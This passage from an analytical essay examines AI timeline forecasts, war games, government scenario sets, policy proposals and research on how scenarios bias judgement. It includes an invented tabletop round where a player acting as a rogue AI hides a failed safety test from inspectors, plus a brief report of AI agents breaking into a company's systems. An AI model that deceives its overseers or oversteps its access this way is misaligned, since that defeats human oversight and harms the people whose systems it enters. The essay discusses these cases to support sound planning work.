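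Whether Musk's prediction is read narrowly or generally makes less difference than it does for Amodei's claim. In mathematics, AI now arguably surpasses any single person, but most of the evidence for this came in autumn 2026, after Musk's deadline for AI smarter than any human. With less than four weeks left in 2026, AI still falls short on a general reading, because METR found the models' attempts to design evaluations useless.

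### Testing Todd's rule

Todd suggests that when the leaders said six months, anyone who expected six to 18 would have done pretty well. He doesn't explain how to apply this to longer forecasts, which might take up to three times as long as predicted or up to a year longer.

| Statement | Promised delay | Actual delay | Latest date if delays triple | Latest date if delays grow by a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
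| 90% of code at Anthropic | 6 months | Probably 15 months or less | September 2026 | September 2026 |
| 90% of code everywhere | 6 months | More than 21 months | September 2026 | September 2026 |
| Research intern | 11 months | 11 months, by OpenAI's grading | July 2028 | September 2027 |
| Musk's AGI | 19 months | More than 31 months | February 2029 | December 2026 |
| Powerful AI | 24 months | More than 21 months | March 2031 | March 2028 |

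The rule holds for the predictions about the intern and about code at Anthropic, but not for the one about code everywhere. It has not yet failed for AGI and powerful AI, but if delays can triple the predicted wait, Anthropic's "early 2027" could mean any time up to 2031, which is too vague to plan around.

Both successes concern work inside the speaker's own company, which leaders can see directly and can assign people and chips to. Altman called the two research goals the "core thrust" of OpenAI's research programme, so his dates were plans as much as predictions. Todd also derived his rule from 18 months of unusually fast progress, and in a slower period the same promises would have taken longer to fulfil.

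### What the speakers know and what they gain

Company heads see unreleased models, training plans and chip orders long before anyone else. They also gain if people believe their forecasts, because a company that seems close to AGI attracts investors, staff and publicity more easily. Intelligibberish calls such forecasts marketing.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs the AI: Futures and Responsibility programme at Cambridge University, offered a kinder explanation in Fortune (2025). He said that optimists about current methods are more likely to join the companies developing them. Leaders may therefore be sincere but unrepresentative. If so, agreement among Amodei, Altman and Musk adds little evidence, since all three run AI companies partly because they expected rapid progress.

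Commercial motives do not explain everything AI companies and their leaders publish. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki warned of growing dangers and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules on the same weekend as OpenAI's announcement about its intern. Warnings can advertise a product's power, but rules would also bind OpenAI. It makes sense to give more weight to statements that could harm the speaker's interests. One example is Anthropic's warning to investors in November that it might soon reach its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, since investors can sue over misleading filings.

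Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though AI had automated some of the work. But The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that on 29 November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, as a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Faridi (2026), in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*, attributes the remarks to an interview with the Financial Times.

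Both accounts can be true. AI might do a large share of the work on each new model while overall progress stays on its old trend, for instance because new ideas are getting harder to find. The lab had also released more models since October, and AI may have helped more with those. But each account suits its audience, since a safety report is more reassuring if AI isn't speeding up its own development, and an interview about a lab's competitive position is more impressive if it is.

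The October finding is better evidence about speed than faster releases are, because it is based on a capability index that had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt. Kavukcuoglu also credited the faster releases to self-improvement, but a company can release more models by dividing the same progress among them. Google DeepMind could settle much of the question by publishing the same index for the models it has released since.

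## Scenarios in war games, official planning and policy proposals

Planners usually have to decide what to do before anyone knows whether Altman's date or Amodei's is right. A scenario can help them rehearse a crisis or find flaws in a plan while mistakes are still easy to fix. Wrong dates undermine some of these uses but hardly affect others.

### A war game about AI

A tabletop exercise is a war game in which people talk through a crisis, each playing a part. AI Futures Project runs one set in the world of *AI 2027*. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* is an account of it by a player who took the part of a rogue AI. About a dozen people sat around a conference table. One played the US president, another played the president's chief of staff, and a third represented everyone who works on AI safety.

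The organisers took the pace of AI progress from *AI 2027*, so the players did not have to agree on when AI would become superhuman before discussing how to respond. An invented round shows how an exercise like this can work:

1. The facilitator announces that it is August 2027 and that the leading company's AI now outperforms its best researchers.
2. The players confer, some of them in private. The president asks the head of the company whether the AI is safe, and hears that it is.
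3. Each player tells the facilitator what they will do. The president orders an inspection. The person playing the AI secretly decides to hide a failed safety test.
4. The facilitator decides what happens, by judgement or with dice, and tells each player only what that person could know. The inspectors report no problems.
5. The clock moves forward a few months, and the next round begins.
6. After the last round, the players reveal their secrets in a debriefing. The president learns that the company had let the AI prepare the files for the inspectors.

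In this version, a person decides what the AI tries to do, within the capabilities set by the scenario. That person can invent deceptions that no rule book would include. But someone told to play a rogue AI will naturally scheme, so the game cannot show how likely real AIs are to scheme.

Intelligence Rising has a longer record. Researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State universities designed it to let decision-makers test their assumptions, according to *Intelligence Rising* by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). It has five versions for different audiences, including an online role-playing game and an educational board game. Players usually form four teams representing AI companies and governments such as the US and China.

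*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of people who ran 43 of these games over four years. In the games, the companies usually end up racing each other. They stress safety to governments but often neglect it internally. Governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying a transformative AI, and Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that the developers have grown more worried about this over time. They also concluded that misinformation and bias would cause many problems well before AI became transformative.

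These lessons are the facilitators' impressions of a game they helped run. A game about an AI race will tend to produce races, and 43 sessions with similar rules are far from 43 independent tests. The companies' double talk is more interesting, because a race could happen without it. Players risk nothing by starting a war, so how often they attack in the game is a poor guide to how likely real attacks are.

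Players in the AI Futures exercise cannot confirm the pace of *AI 2027*, because the organisers built that pace into the game. *AI 2027* also drew on earlier exercises for its account of how governments and companies might behave. If later players behave the same way, this may show only that similar people find the same story natural.

An exercise can still be useful if it assumes the wrong date for superhuman AI. For example, players might find that nobody in the government has the authority to order an inspection. That gap would exist whether superhuman AI arrived in 2027 or 2035, and officials could check the law immediately to confirm it.

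### Official sets of futures

Each game follows one course of events. Governments can test a policy against several by publishing contrasting scenarios, much as Shell did for its managers. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK government's Foresight programme, describes five ways that AI could develop by 2030 and affect security, geopolitics, the economy and society. It calls them "plausible and stretching" and is meant to help officials write policies that work in more than one of them. The government published an earlier version in 2025 and updated it in June 2026.

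*AI 2027* links each event to the one before, so readers can challenge a particular step. A set of five scenarios cannot cover each in as much detail, but readers are less likely to mistake one of them for the official forecast. The five British scenarios also all end in 2030. If AGI arrives three years sooner than most people expected, 2030 will look more like the faster scenarios than the slower ones, and a policy that officials have tested against all five should not depend on which scenario occurs.

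The think tank CFG arranged its own five scenarios along two axes, how fast AI progresses and how concentrated its development is. CFG admits that it has not defined these axes precisely. Its staff drafted the scenarios in stages and held structured feedback sessions with independent experts. CFG also got informal feedback from other scenario writers, including the *AI 2027* team. Any agreement between CFG and that team is therefore not fully independent evidence.

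A set of scenarios can also go out of date. In CFG's slowest scenario, "The Plateau", models in 2026 still fumble basic reasoning tasks, and a shortage of data limits progress. AI now writes most of the leading companies' code and has solved open problems in mathematics, so planners should replace this scenario with a slow one that starts from what AI can do today. Otherwise, the set will look balanced even though one of its scenarios is no longer possible.

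Some sets of scenarios give numbers for each future. For *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) built a model that estimates how an assumed path of AI capabilities would affect output and jobs by 2030. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth and a tenth of a point to unemployment. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, the economy grows by 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. They also surveyed American adults, whose median answers fitted the middle scenario, where output rises by 8% and cognitive employment falls by 4%.

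The paper's publisher and sponsor, the Anthropic Institute, has an interest in how people imagine AI's economic effects. Readers can at least change the model's assumed path of AI and see what follows, which is harder to do with a story, but they cannot use the model to work out which path to expect.

### A scenario that recommends

On 9 July 2026, the group behind *AI 2027* published a scenario of a different kind. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", describes what its six authors think governments should do. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the US and China agree in 2029 to stop racing and delay it until 2040. The deal has four main parts:

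- Governments forbid the rapid acceleration that would result from letting AI take over AI research.
- Companies publish their AI research, including how they train their models, although customers' conversations stay private.
- Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, so no single company or country controls the best AI.
- If the deal collapses, each side can destroy the computing power that the other has added since it was signed.

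The last part addresses the risk that the deal breaks down after a delay. The world would keep building chips during the delay, so the race would restart with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much computing power and go even faster. One proposal is for the US to build its new data centres in Mongolia and China to build its own in Canada, where the other side could destroy them without bloodshed.

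A short policy paper could easily miss this problem, and the authors think most AI policy proposals would run into similar trouble if someone wrote out in detail how they were supposed to succeed. They call this test "scenario scrutiny". Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, wants other people to write competing scenarios for rival proposals, because nobody has publicly worked one out in nearly as much depth. He has an obvious interest in that comparison, but the suggestion is good, because it is hard to compare a plan whose drawbacks are spelled out with one that is too vague for anyone to identify its drawbacks.

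People who write a scenario may still miss important problems. One reader commented under the launch post that the scenario never considers a government takeover of the AI companies, which the reader thought politically likely. The reader doubted that a government that feared superintelligence would leave it in private hands. Others object to the aim. Semafor reports criticism from accelerationists, who want faster AI development and reject the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity.

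People could misread the date in the title in the same way as "2027". AI Futures Project chose 2040 as the date that governments could achieve by acting, and did not move its forecast to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls the scenario a "wish list", but the authors present part of it as a prediction. They recommend the deal and predict what would follow from it. Nobody can score those predictions if governments never sign such a deal.

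Kokotajlo thinks that a catastrophe would still have about a 15% chance if governments adopted something like Plan A. A government considering the deal should compare that with the risk of going without it, and he thinks that under current conditions AIs are more likely than not to turn on people. Both estimates are his own judgements, and the case for the plan depends on the difference between them. The authors put the chance of adoption at 5–20%, so the chance that governments adopt the plan and it avoids catastrophe is 4–17% (0.05 × 0.85 to 0.20 × 0.85). That range is low mainly because governments probably won't adopt the plan, so it doesn't show whether adopting it would reduce the risk.

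The slowdown in Plan A is also slow only compared with *AI 2027*. Plan A's world economy grows about 200-fold in the 2030s, doubling between seven and eight times in a decade. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, the economy grows 15% a year and doubles about every five years. The two scenarios cover different periods, but a planner who treats "extreme" as the upper limit will not be ready for a course that another group of forecasters considers cautious.

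### Kokotajlo's Senate testimony

On 30 September 2026, Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee at a hearing about attacks by AI agents. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, said Altman had declined an invitation to appear (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

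In a five-minute speech, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) left out the dated story and estimated about a 50% chance that AI companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028. This estimate is much harder to misread than a title with a year in it, but it soon went out of date, because by November he and his colleagues expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

Kokotajlo wanted far more openness about what happens inside AI companies. He complained that METR had been allowed to investigate only one of several incidents and had spent only six days on the premises. He also wanted companies to move computing power away from AI research. By recent estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic each devote about half of theirs to it, and he suggested 10% as an example.

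Cutting researchers' share of a company's computing power from 50% to 10% would leave them with a fifth of what they had. In the simple model in which labour and experiments matter equally, progress in algorithms would fall to √0.2, or 45%, of its former speed. It would fall to 20% if the AIs that supply much of the labour also lost four fifths of their computing power. But if the company's total computing power tripled every year, researchers would regain their original amount after about a year and a half, so a fixed percentage would delay research rather than hold it at a safe level.

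Kokotajlo also told the senators they could check whether a slowdown was real by seeing whether the trends towards automated research at the two companies bent downwards.

Hawley favoured making companies pay for the damage their AI causes. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes his call for new rules as at odds with much of his party and the White House. A liability law does not depend on a forecast, because it applies whenever the damage happens. But companies would pay only after the damage was done, which would help little in the takeover that Kokotajlo fears.

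### RAND's planning advice

Openness about AI research would be useful under almost any forecast, while limiting that research makes much more sense if automation is close. This distinction is central to the advice of Sarma and colleagues, who call a measure robust if it is worth taking whether AI transforms society in 2030 or 2050. Training officials to test AI systems is one example. Other measures are worth taking only if AGI is near, or only if it is far away, and planners should state which date they have assumed.

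They advise choosing futures that are plausible, would matter a great deal and would be hard to cope with, especially if nobody has prepared for them. Plans for a difficult future often work in an easier one, but the reverse is less often true. The advice also matches each kind of policy to different evidence.

| Policy | When to act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | When an AI shows a dangerous ability, before its release | A model that can help to design a pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists |
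| Research, education and infrastructure | Continuously | Stopping and restarting with each new forecast wastes years of work |
| Help for workers | When jobs, wages or productivity change | Officials can measure these effects and adjust |

The last row has an exception. Officials can wait for job losses before they pay benefits, but they need years to pass the laws and set up the payment systems.

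Sarma and colleagues recommend using observable triggers to decide when to reconsider a plan. For example, they say planners should revise any plan that assumes AGI is far off if AI can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research.

Events in 2026 show how hard such triggers are to write. AI may already have met the first trigger in Greenblatt's trials on two big software projects, but METR's 50% time horizon of up to 27 hours is a little over three working days. For the second, OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent days for each human day implies that AI does about three quarters of the work, but people at Google DeepMind were still involved in most code changes. A planner could use these facts to argue that either trigger has or hasn't been met, so the triggers need resolution criteria as strict as those in a forecasting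 contest.

The RAND review warns against "trip wires" that would set off a fixed response. AI has passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks that were supposed to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. The right response may also depend on circumstances that nobody foresaw. Sarma and colleagues therefore want indicators to guide a continuing assessment. This is sensible, but officials can easily postpone an assessment that has no deadline. A government could commit to holding a review within, say, 30 days of a trigger, and leave the response open.

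### One decision with two arrival dates

Suppose a government is deciding in January 2027 whether to build a payment system for people who lose their jobs to AI. The system would cost $3 billion and take three years to build. Mass job losses will begin in either January 2030 or January 2040. These figures are invented.

If the government builds the system now and the losses come in 2040, it pays $0.2 billion a year for ten years to maintain a system nobody uses. If it waits for clear signs and the losses come in 2030, workers go without help for three years, at a cost to society of $10 billion a year. If it waits and the losses come in 2040, the signs appear early enough for the government to finish the system in time.

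The government could also pass the laws and finish the design now, which would leave one year of construction. The total building cost would stay the same, but keeping the plans current would cost $0.05 billion a year from 2030.

| Choice | Total cost if job losses begin in 2030 | Total cost if they begin in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | $3 billion | $5 billion |
| Prepare now, build later | $13 billion | $3.5 billion |
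| Wait | $33 billion | $3 billion |

Building too soon wastes $2 billion compared with waiting, while waiting too long costs $30 billion more than building now. If the government has only these two choices, it should build when the probability of the early date, p, satisfies

p > cost of acting too soon / (cost of acting too soon + cost of acting too late) = 2 / (2 + 30) = 6%.

If preparing is an option, waiting is cheapest on average only when p, the probability of the early date, is below about 2%. Preparing is cheapest from there to about 13%, and building is cheapest above that. Someone who gives the early date a 20% chance and someone who gives it 80% should therefore both build, and they don't need to agree on timelines first.

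A limit on AI research is different because acting too soon is expensive. If acting too soon would delay useful products worth $30 billion, and acting too late would also cost $30 billion, the threshold for acting is a 50% chance. Two people who put the chance at 40% and 60% would then choose differently, so better forecasts would be worth paying for.

The threshold also depends on which harms planners count. Sarma and colleagues note that premature rules can favour large companies over start-ups and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. Planners may therefore underestimate the harm from acting too soon. They can also justify almost any precaution by assuming a large enough harm from acting too late. If that harm is a thousand times the harm from acting too soon, the threshold falls to 0.1%, a probability no forecaster can estimate reliably.

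Whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2030 matters for this payment system. The RAND review says the difference has "limited operational consequence", which may be true for research programmes that will run for decades. But if mass job losses began in January 2028, even a government that started building the system at once would have it ready two years late. It would also need a measure it could take within months, such as extending the unemployment benefits it already pays.

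### Forecasts that change events

People can change the outcome of a forecast by acting on it. Suppose a disaster has a 70% chance of happening if the government does nothing and a 20% chance if it acts, and the government will act only if the published forecast is at least 50%. No published number can then match the real chance, because any forecast of 50% or more prompts the government to act, which lowers the chance to 20%, while any lower forecast leaves it at 70%.

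The forecaster can avoid this by publishing both numbers, each with its condition. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts for a related reason. An official who hears only that an event has a 20% chance does not learn whether a particular policy would change that chance.

The same forecast can also push people in opposite directions. Kokotajlo wants forecasts of short timelines to persuade governments to slow AI down, but the senators at the hearing disagreed about whether slowing down would give China the lead. Anyone who expects superintelligence to decide the contest between the United States and China could take an early date as a reason to go faster. In Intelligence Rising, players sometimes attacked because they believed a rival was about to win. A forecast that specifies the year and the winner could encourage that belief even if the forecast was wrong.

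Optimistic forecasts can hasten what they predict by attracting investors, but forecasts of job losses may make what they predict less likely. If students avoid computer science because they expect AI to do the work, fewer graduates will be looking for programming jobs when AI can do them, and unemployment among programmers will be lower than predicted.

Showing that a particular scenario changed policy is much harder. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance has read *AI 2027*, but more than a year after its publication, the White House still opposed the kind of regulation that Hawley wanted. The scenario probably helped Kokotajlo get a hearing in the Senate, though senators were there mainly because of a real attack.

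If a warning persuades people to slow down, the forecast may miss its date, so forecasters may be tempted to explain every missed date as a warning that worked. A forecaster who gives that explanation should be able to name who slowed down, when, and what they gave up. Kokotajlo cannot easily give it for *AI 2027*, because he told the Senate that Amodei, Altman and Musk had all agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" but had not yet meaningfully done so.

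## Whether detailed stories help or harm judgement

A scenario can change what its readers believe even if no government acts on it. Psychologists have found that adding detail to an event can make people rate it as more likely, even though the detail makes it less likely. But a story can also correct readers who had wrongly dismissed a possibility, and most AI forecasters have recently underestimated progress.

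### Adding a cause to an event

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul in July 1982 and published the results in 1983. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the superpowers would suspend relations. The second group gave a probability more than three times as high as the first, even though a suspension that follows an invasion can't be more likely than a suspension from any cause.

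| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Who estimated | Outcome alone | Outcome with cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | Invasion of Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls 30% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood drowns over 1,000 people in North America | Earthquake in California | 245 students | 2.2% | 3.1% |

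The figures are geometric means, so a few very high answers cannot dominate them. Each forecaster saw only one version of a question, so none knowingly contradicted himself. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has occurred. A diplomatic break would have been fairly likely if Soviet troops had entered Poland, and thinking of this raises people's estimates for the whole sequence.

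They also warned that scenarios favour outcomes that need a chain of likely steps over outcomes that can come about in many unlikely ways. In AI, a takeoff has a memorable route, from automated coding to automated research to superintelligence. A delay could come from a war, a chip shortage, a new law or a failed research idea, but none of these alone makes a convincing story. A reader may therefore underestimate delay even if every step of the takeoff is well argued. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay about these experiments, invites readers to count the details in their favourite futurist's predictions.

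Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* recounts the German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's objection that many such biases disappear when researchers ask about frequencies instead of probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman's own results partly support him. In one survey question, 65% of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had suffered a heart attack than for men who had suffered a heart attack at any age. When students instead estimated how many of 100 men fitted each description, 25% made this error. The error rate fell to 11% among students who estimated how many of the men were over 55 before estimating the combination.

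Readers of *AI 2027* can use this method by imagining 100 futures that start from the present, estimating how many contain superintelligence by a given year, and then estimating in how many of those China also steals the leading model. The second number cannot exceed the first, and people notice this more easily when they are counting.

Another defence of the forecasters in Istanbul is that those who read only about a diplomatic break may never have thought of Poland. If a mention of Poland would have raised their estimate, then the 0.14% was too low, and the detail brought the other group closer to the truth. The experiment shows that the two averages are inconsistent, but not which one was wrong. The superpowers kept up relations in 1983, but that does little to settle which estimate was better, since both were below 1%.

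### What scenario exercises did to experts

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies political forecasting, tested the kind of scenario exercise that consultants sell to companies as a cure for overconfidence. He had political experts work through scenarios about the break-up of Canada and about Japan's economy. Before the exercise, their probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100%. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158%, according to Econlib's 2006 review of Tetlock's book. Imagining each outcome made it seem more likely to the experts, and they did not lower their probabilities for the others to compensate.

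Rescaling the numbers does not undo the damage. Suppose an expert starts with a 70% chance that Canada stays together, 20% that only Quebec leaves and 10% that the whole country falls apart. After the exercise the expert gives 79%, 47% and 32%, which add up to 158%. Dividing each by 1.58 gives 50%, 30% and 20%. The total is right again, but the expert now thinks a break-up of some kind is as likely as not. (These individual figures are invented.)

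Tetlock's experts also raised their probabilities for events that did not happen, so they became less accurate. Tetlock divides experts into "foxes", who are flexible and draw on many ideas, and "hedgehogs", who interpret everything through one theory. Foxes had predicted events more accurately overall, but *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, another account of the book, reports that the scenarios worsened the foxes' scores and left the hedgehogs' unchanged, because hedgehogs dismissed any story that didn't fit their theory. Scores worsened most among foxes who specialised in the subject.

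This is strong evidence that vivid alternatives can confuse capable people, though it comes from only two topics. In both, the experts raised their estimates of things that never happened. The same exercise might help forecasters who start out too sceptical of change, and the AI researchers who didn't expect famous mathematical proofs until the 2050s were far too sceptical. But probabilities for competing futures that add up to 158% are wrong whatever happens, because at most one of those futures can come true.

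Experiments with students have produced more favourable results for scenarios. Paul Schoemaker reported in 1993 that business students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with scenarios. Twenty years later, Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found that a full scenario exercise made management students less sensitive to framing, such as whether a choice is described by its gains or its losses. Neither experiment tested whether scenarios improved decisions in real organisations. Wider ranges help only people whose ranges are too narrow. In the 2025 survey of AI progress, the ranges were too narrow in the revenue forecasts but not in the forecasts for AI research problems.

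Later work suggests that better instructions can prevent Tetlock's error. In the forecasting tournaments that US intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011, his team trained some volunteers in probabilistic reasoning and others in developing scenarios. *Better forecasting* (Collins) describes the scenario training, which covered drivers of change and best and worst cases but also taught people to make their probabilities add up to 100%. Training in probability produced the clearest measured gains. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that less than an hour of it improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% over four years of tournaments. This is a modest gain, which would improve a score of 0.20 to between 0.178 and 0.188.

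Evidence that scenario planning improves an organisation's results is much weaker. Shell's success with the oil crisis is famous, but companies that used scenarios and were still surprised seldom publicise it. Scholars had also spent more than a decade opening their papers by complaining that the method lacked theory, as Spaniol and Rowland note in *The Scenario Planning Paradox* (2017).

### What writers and readers gain from detail

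Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could usefully stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome was feasible, but they objected to using scenarios as the main way of estimating probabilities. Lifland's defence of *AI 2027* on AXRP is compatible with this. He said that many people had talked about an AI takeover without working out what it would look like, and that a concrete story gave others something to disagree with. He thought vague statements were more likely to be true, but that specific hypotheses could be worth stating even if each was unlikely.

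Writing out the steps can also expose contradictions that an abstract argument hides. The *AI 2027* team failed to write a believable long pause, and writing *Plan A* revealed that a delay could make a later race faster. Neither finding depends on how probable the story is.

Detail makes a forecast easier to prove wrong, too, as happened to the scenario's claims about the stock market and protests in Washington.

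Lifland's other reason, which is harder to accept without reservations, is that a scenario feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument and that people are more likely to read it to the end. That sense of urgency may help a reader who understood the argument but never took it seriously. But a vivid scenario has the same effect whether or not the argument is sound, and Tetlock's experts show how easily people mistake the effort of imagining a future for evidence that it is coming. Scenarios are a good way to find possibilities one had failed to consider, but estimates of how likely those possibilities are should come from other sources.

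### Objections to AI scenarios

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree with more than the dates. They call AI a normal technology, meaning that it resembles electricity or the internet, which changed the world enormously but gradually. Companies have to turn a new ability into products, and customers then have to reorganise their work around those products. This can take decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Nobody can predict this process in detail, so they want governments to invest in resilience, society's capacity to limit harm and recover from it, for example through better computer security. They also fear that policies designed for imminent superintelligence could backfire. Restricting powerful AI to a few companies, for instance, would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

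Resilience remains useful when a forecast is wrong, but it cannot replace forecasting altogether. A government with a limited budget must still decide whether to strengthen computers in hospitals or in power stations first, and one that expected AI hacking in 2030 would have spent too little by 2026.

The *AI 2027* team replies that slow adoption would not prevent a takeoff inside one company. So the disagreement is largely about whether AI can become very powerful without first spreading through society. In a joint essay in November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and members of the *AI 2027* team agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until it reached a strong form of AGI, and that strong AGI would not be normal if companies developed and deployed it within a few years. They still disagreed, mainly about whether and when companies would develop and deploy it.

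The scenario authors moved their dates earlier in response to events in 2026, while slow effects on jobs and output continued to fit the normal-technology view. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, tries to be fair to both sides. He is broadly sympathetic to sceptics such as Narayanan, partly because extraordinary transformations are rare and call for extraordinary evidence. But he thinks the best sceptical arguments dispute how fast and how far AI will go, not its direction. He finds none of them decisive, so he argues that sceptics must accept that the believers might be right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions. This is a substantial concession, because a society can be unprepared even for a change that takes fifteen years rather than two.

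Gary Marcus is blunter, calling *AI 2027* fiction presented as science. The charge has some merit, given the misleading graph and the guesswork that titotal found behind the dates. Readers who took the supplements for established science were misled, even if no one intended to mislead them.

Lifland in effect answers that the team tried to get the important points right and filled in the rest with specifics it knew to be unlikely. The team also published its models, which is how titotal found the faults, and later graded its own predictions. Someone writing ordinary fiction has no reason to do any of this. Calling a forecast fiction is also an unreliable guide to whether it will come true. Marcus, for example, had also dismissed Schmidt's forecast about mathematics as fantasy. It is fairer to judge a scenario claim by claim, asking what would prove each one wrong.

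### Joining scenarios to probabilities

Peter Scoblic, who studies strategic foresight, and Tetlock proposed a way to use scenarios to imagine possible futures without relying on them to judge the odds. In *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020), they argue that scenarios are too broad and forecasts too narrow. A set of scenarios in which China triumphs, rises, stagnates or implodes covers so much that an official cannot act on it. A forecast about one skirmish in the South China Sea is precise, but reveals little about China's place in the world in thirty years.

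Forecasters cannot put a probability on the big question because nobody has defined "triumph" exactly. Scoblic and Tetlock require each question to pass a "clairvoyance test", meaning that someone who could see the future should be able to answer it without asking what it means. "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes the test, unlike "Will I fall in love?" Long time horizons are also a problem, since even the best forecasters do little better than chance on events three to five years away.

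Their solution is to derive a cluster of short-range questions from each scenario. For a scenario in which China triumphs, the questions included whether its economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023 and whether it would control a particular disputed island by the end of 2020. No single answer decides between the scenarios, but planners should take notice if the forecasts for a varied cluster all move the same way. *Future Indices*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes this as a way to close the gap between what people can measure and what they want to know.

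Intelligence agencies have long watched for warning signs such as large troop movements. Scoblic and Tetlock think question clusters improve on this practice because exact wording stops an analyst who believes in a scenario from treating every ambiguous event as confirmation. They also think a change in the forecast can serve as a warning before the event occurs.

RAND and Metaculus have since turned the idea into a procedure. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, by Agachi, Jørgensen and Hickman, starts with the decision officials face, then breaks each scenario into the forces behind it and the signals those forces would produce. Planners turn the signals into questions and keep those with the most informative answers. As the forecasts change, the planners revise the scenarios and brief officials in time for the next round of planning. RAND and Metaculus call the approach exploratory. This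 is accurate because the strongest evidence so far is about forecasting tournaments, not the combined method.

### An example about automated AI research

Suppose a government agency wants to know in December 2026 how AI research will develop by the end of 2028. It writes three scenarios and defines them so that exactly one will come true:

- **Takeoff.** AI takes over most AI research, and progress keeps accelerating.
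- **Bottleneck.** AI does nearly all the coding, but limited computing power for experiments keeps progress near its 2026 pace.
- **Slowdown.** Progress falls well below its 2026 pace.

The agency's forecasters assign these scenarios probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20%. They then choose questions that resolve on 30 June 2027 and estimate the probability of a "yes" in each scenario. All the probabilities here are invented.

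| Question | Takeoff | Bottleneck | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does METR report a 50% time horizon of at least 200 hours for a public model? | 60% | 20% | 10% |
| Does Google state in a safety report that AI has significantly accelerated its overall AI research? | 60% | 20% | 5% |
| Do OpenAI and Anthropic together reach $200 billion in annualised revenue? | 65% | 60% | 30% |

The 200 hours is a deliberately demanding threshold. METR's November figure was 27 hours, and doubling every 3.6 months would raise it to only about 110 hours by the end of June. If METR does report 200 hours, the probability of a takeoff becomes

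(0.30 × 0.60) / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.50 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.10) = 60%.

If it does not, the probability falls to 17%. The revenue question gets more headlines but is much less useful for spotting a takeoff, because customers would also buy a lot of AI in the bottleneck scenario. A "yes" would raise the probability of a takeoff only from 30% to 35%.

The agency does not have to wait until June to learn something. Its starting figures imply a 30% chance that METR will report 200 hours (0.18 + 0.10 + 0.02). If an independent group of forecasters gave 60% instead, the agency should find out why before trusting its own scenarios. Suppose the group starts at 30% and moves to 50% in March after a new model comes out. If the agency accepts that forecast, and still thinks each answer would mean the same thing, the probability of a takeoff rises to

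0.50 × 60% + 0.50 × 17% = 39%.

A "yes" on both the METR and Google questions would raise it to 84% if the two were independent within each scenario. They probably aren't, since one unusually good model could both lengthen the time horizon and speed up Google's research. The right figure is between 60% and 84%, and the agency should report that range instead of 84%.

The questions also need rules for awkward cases. METR has changed its tasks before, companies may keep their best models private, and Google may not publish a comparable report by June. An agency that sets these rules in advance can start a review when the probability of a takeoff reaches a chosen level, such as 50%.

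The method still depends on the scenarios people thought to write. A cluster based on Kokotajlo's 2021 story would have included many questions about propaganda and probably none about AI proving famous theorems. Forecasters could have answered every question well and still been surprised. Planners can reduce this risk by asking people who dislike the scenarios to propose some questions, and by reserving some probability for a future nobody has described.
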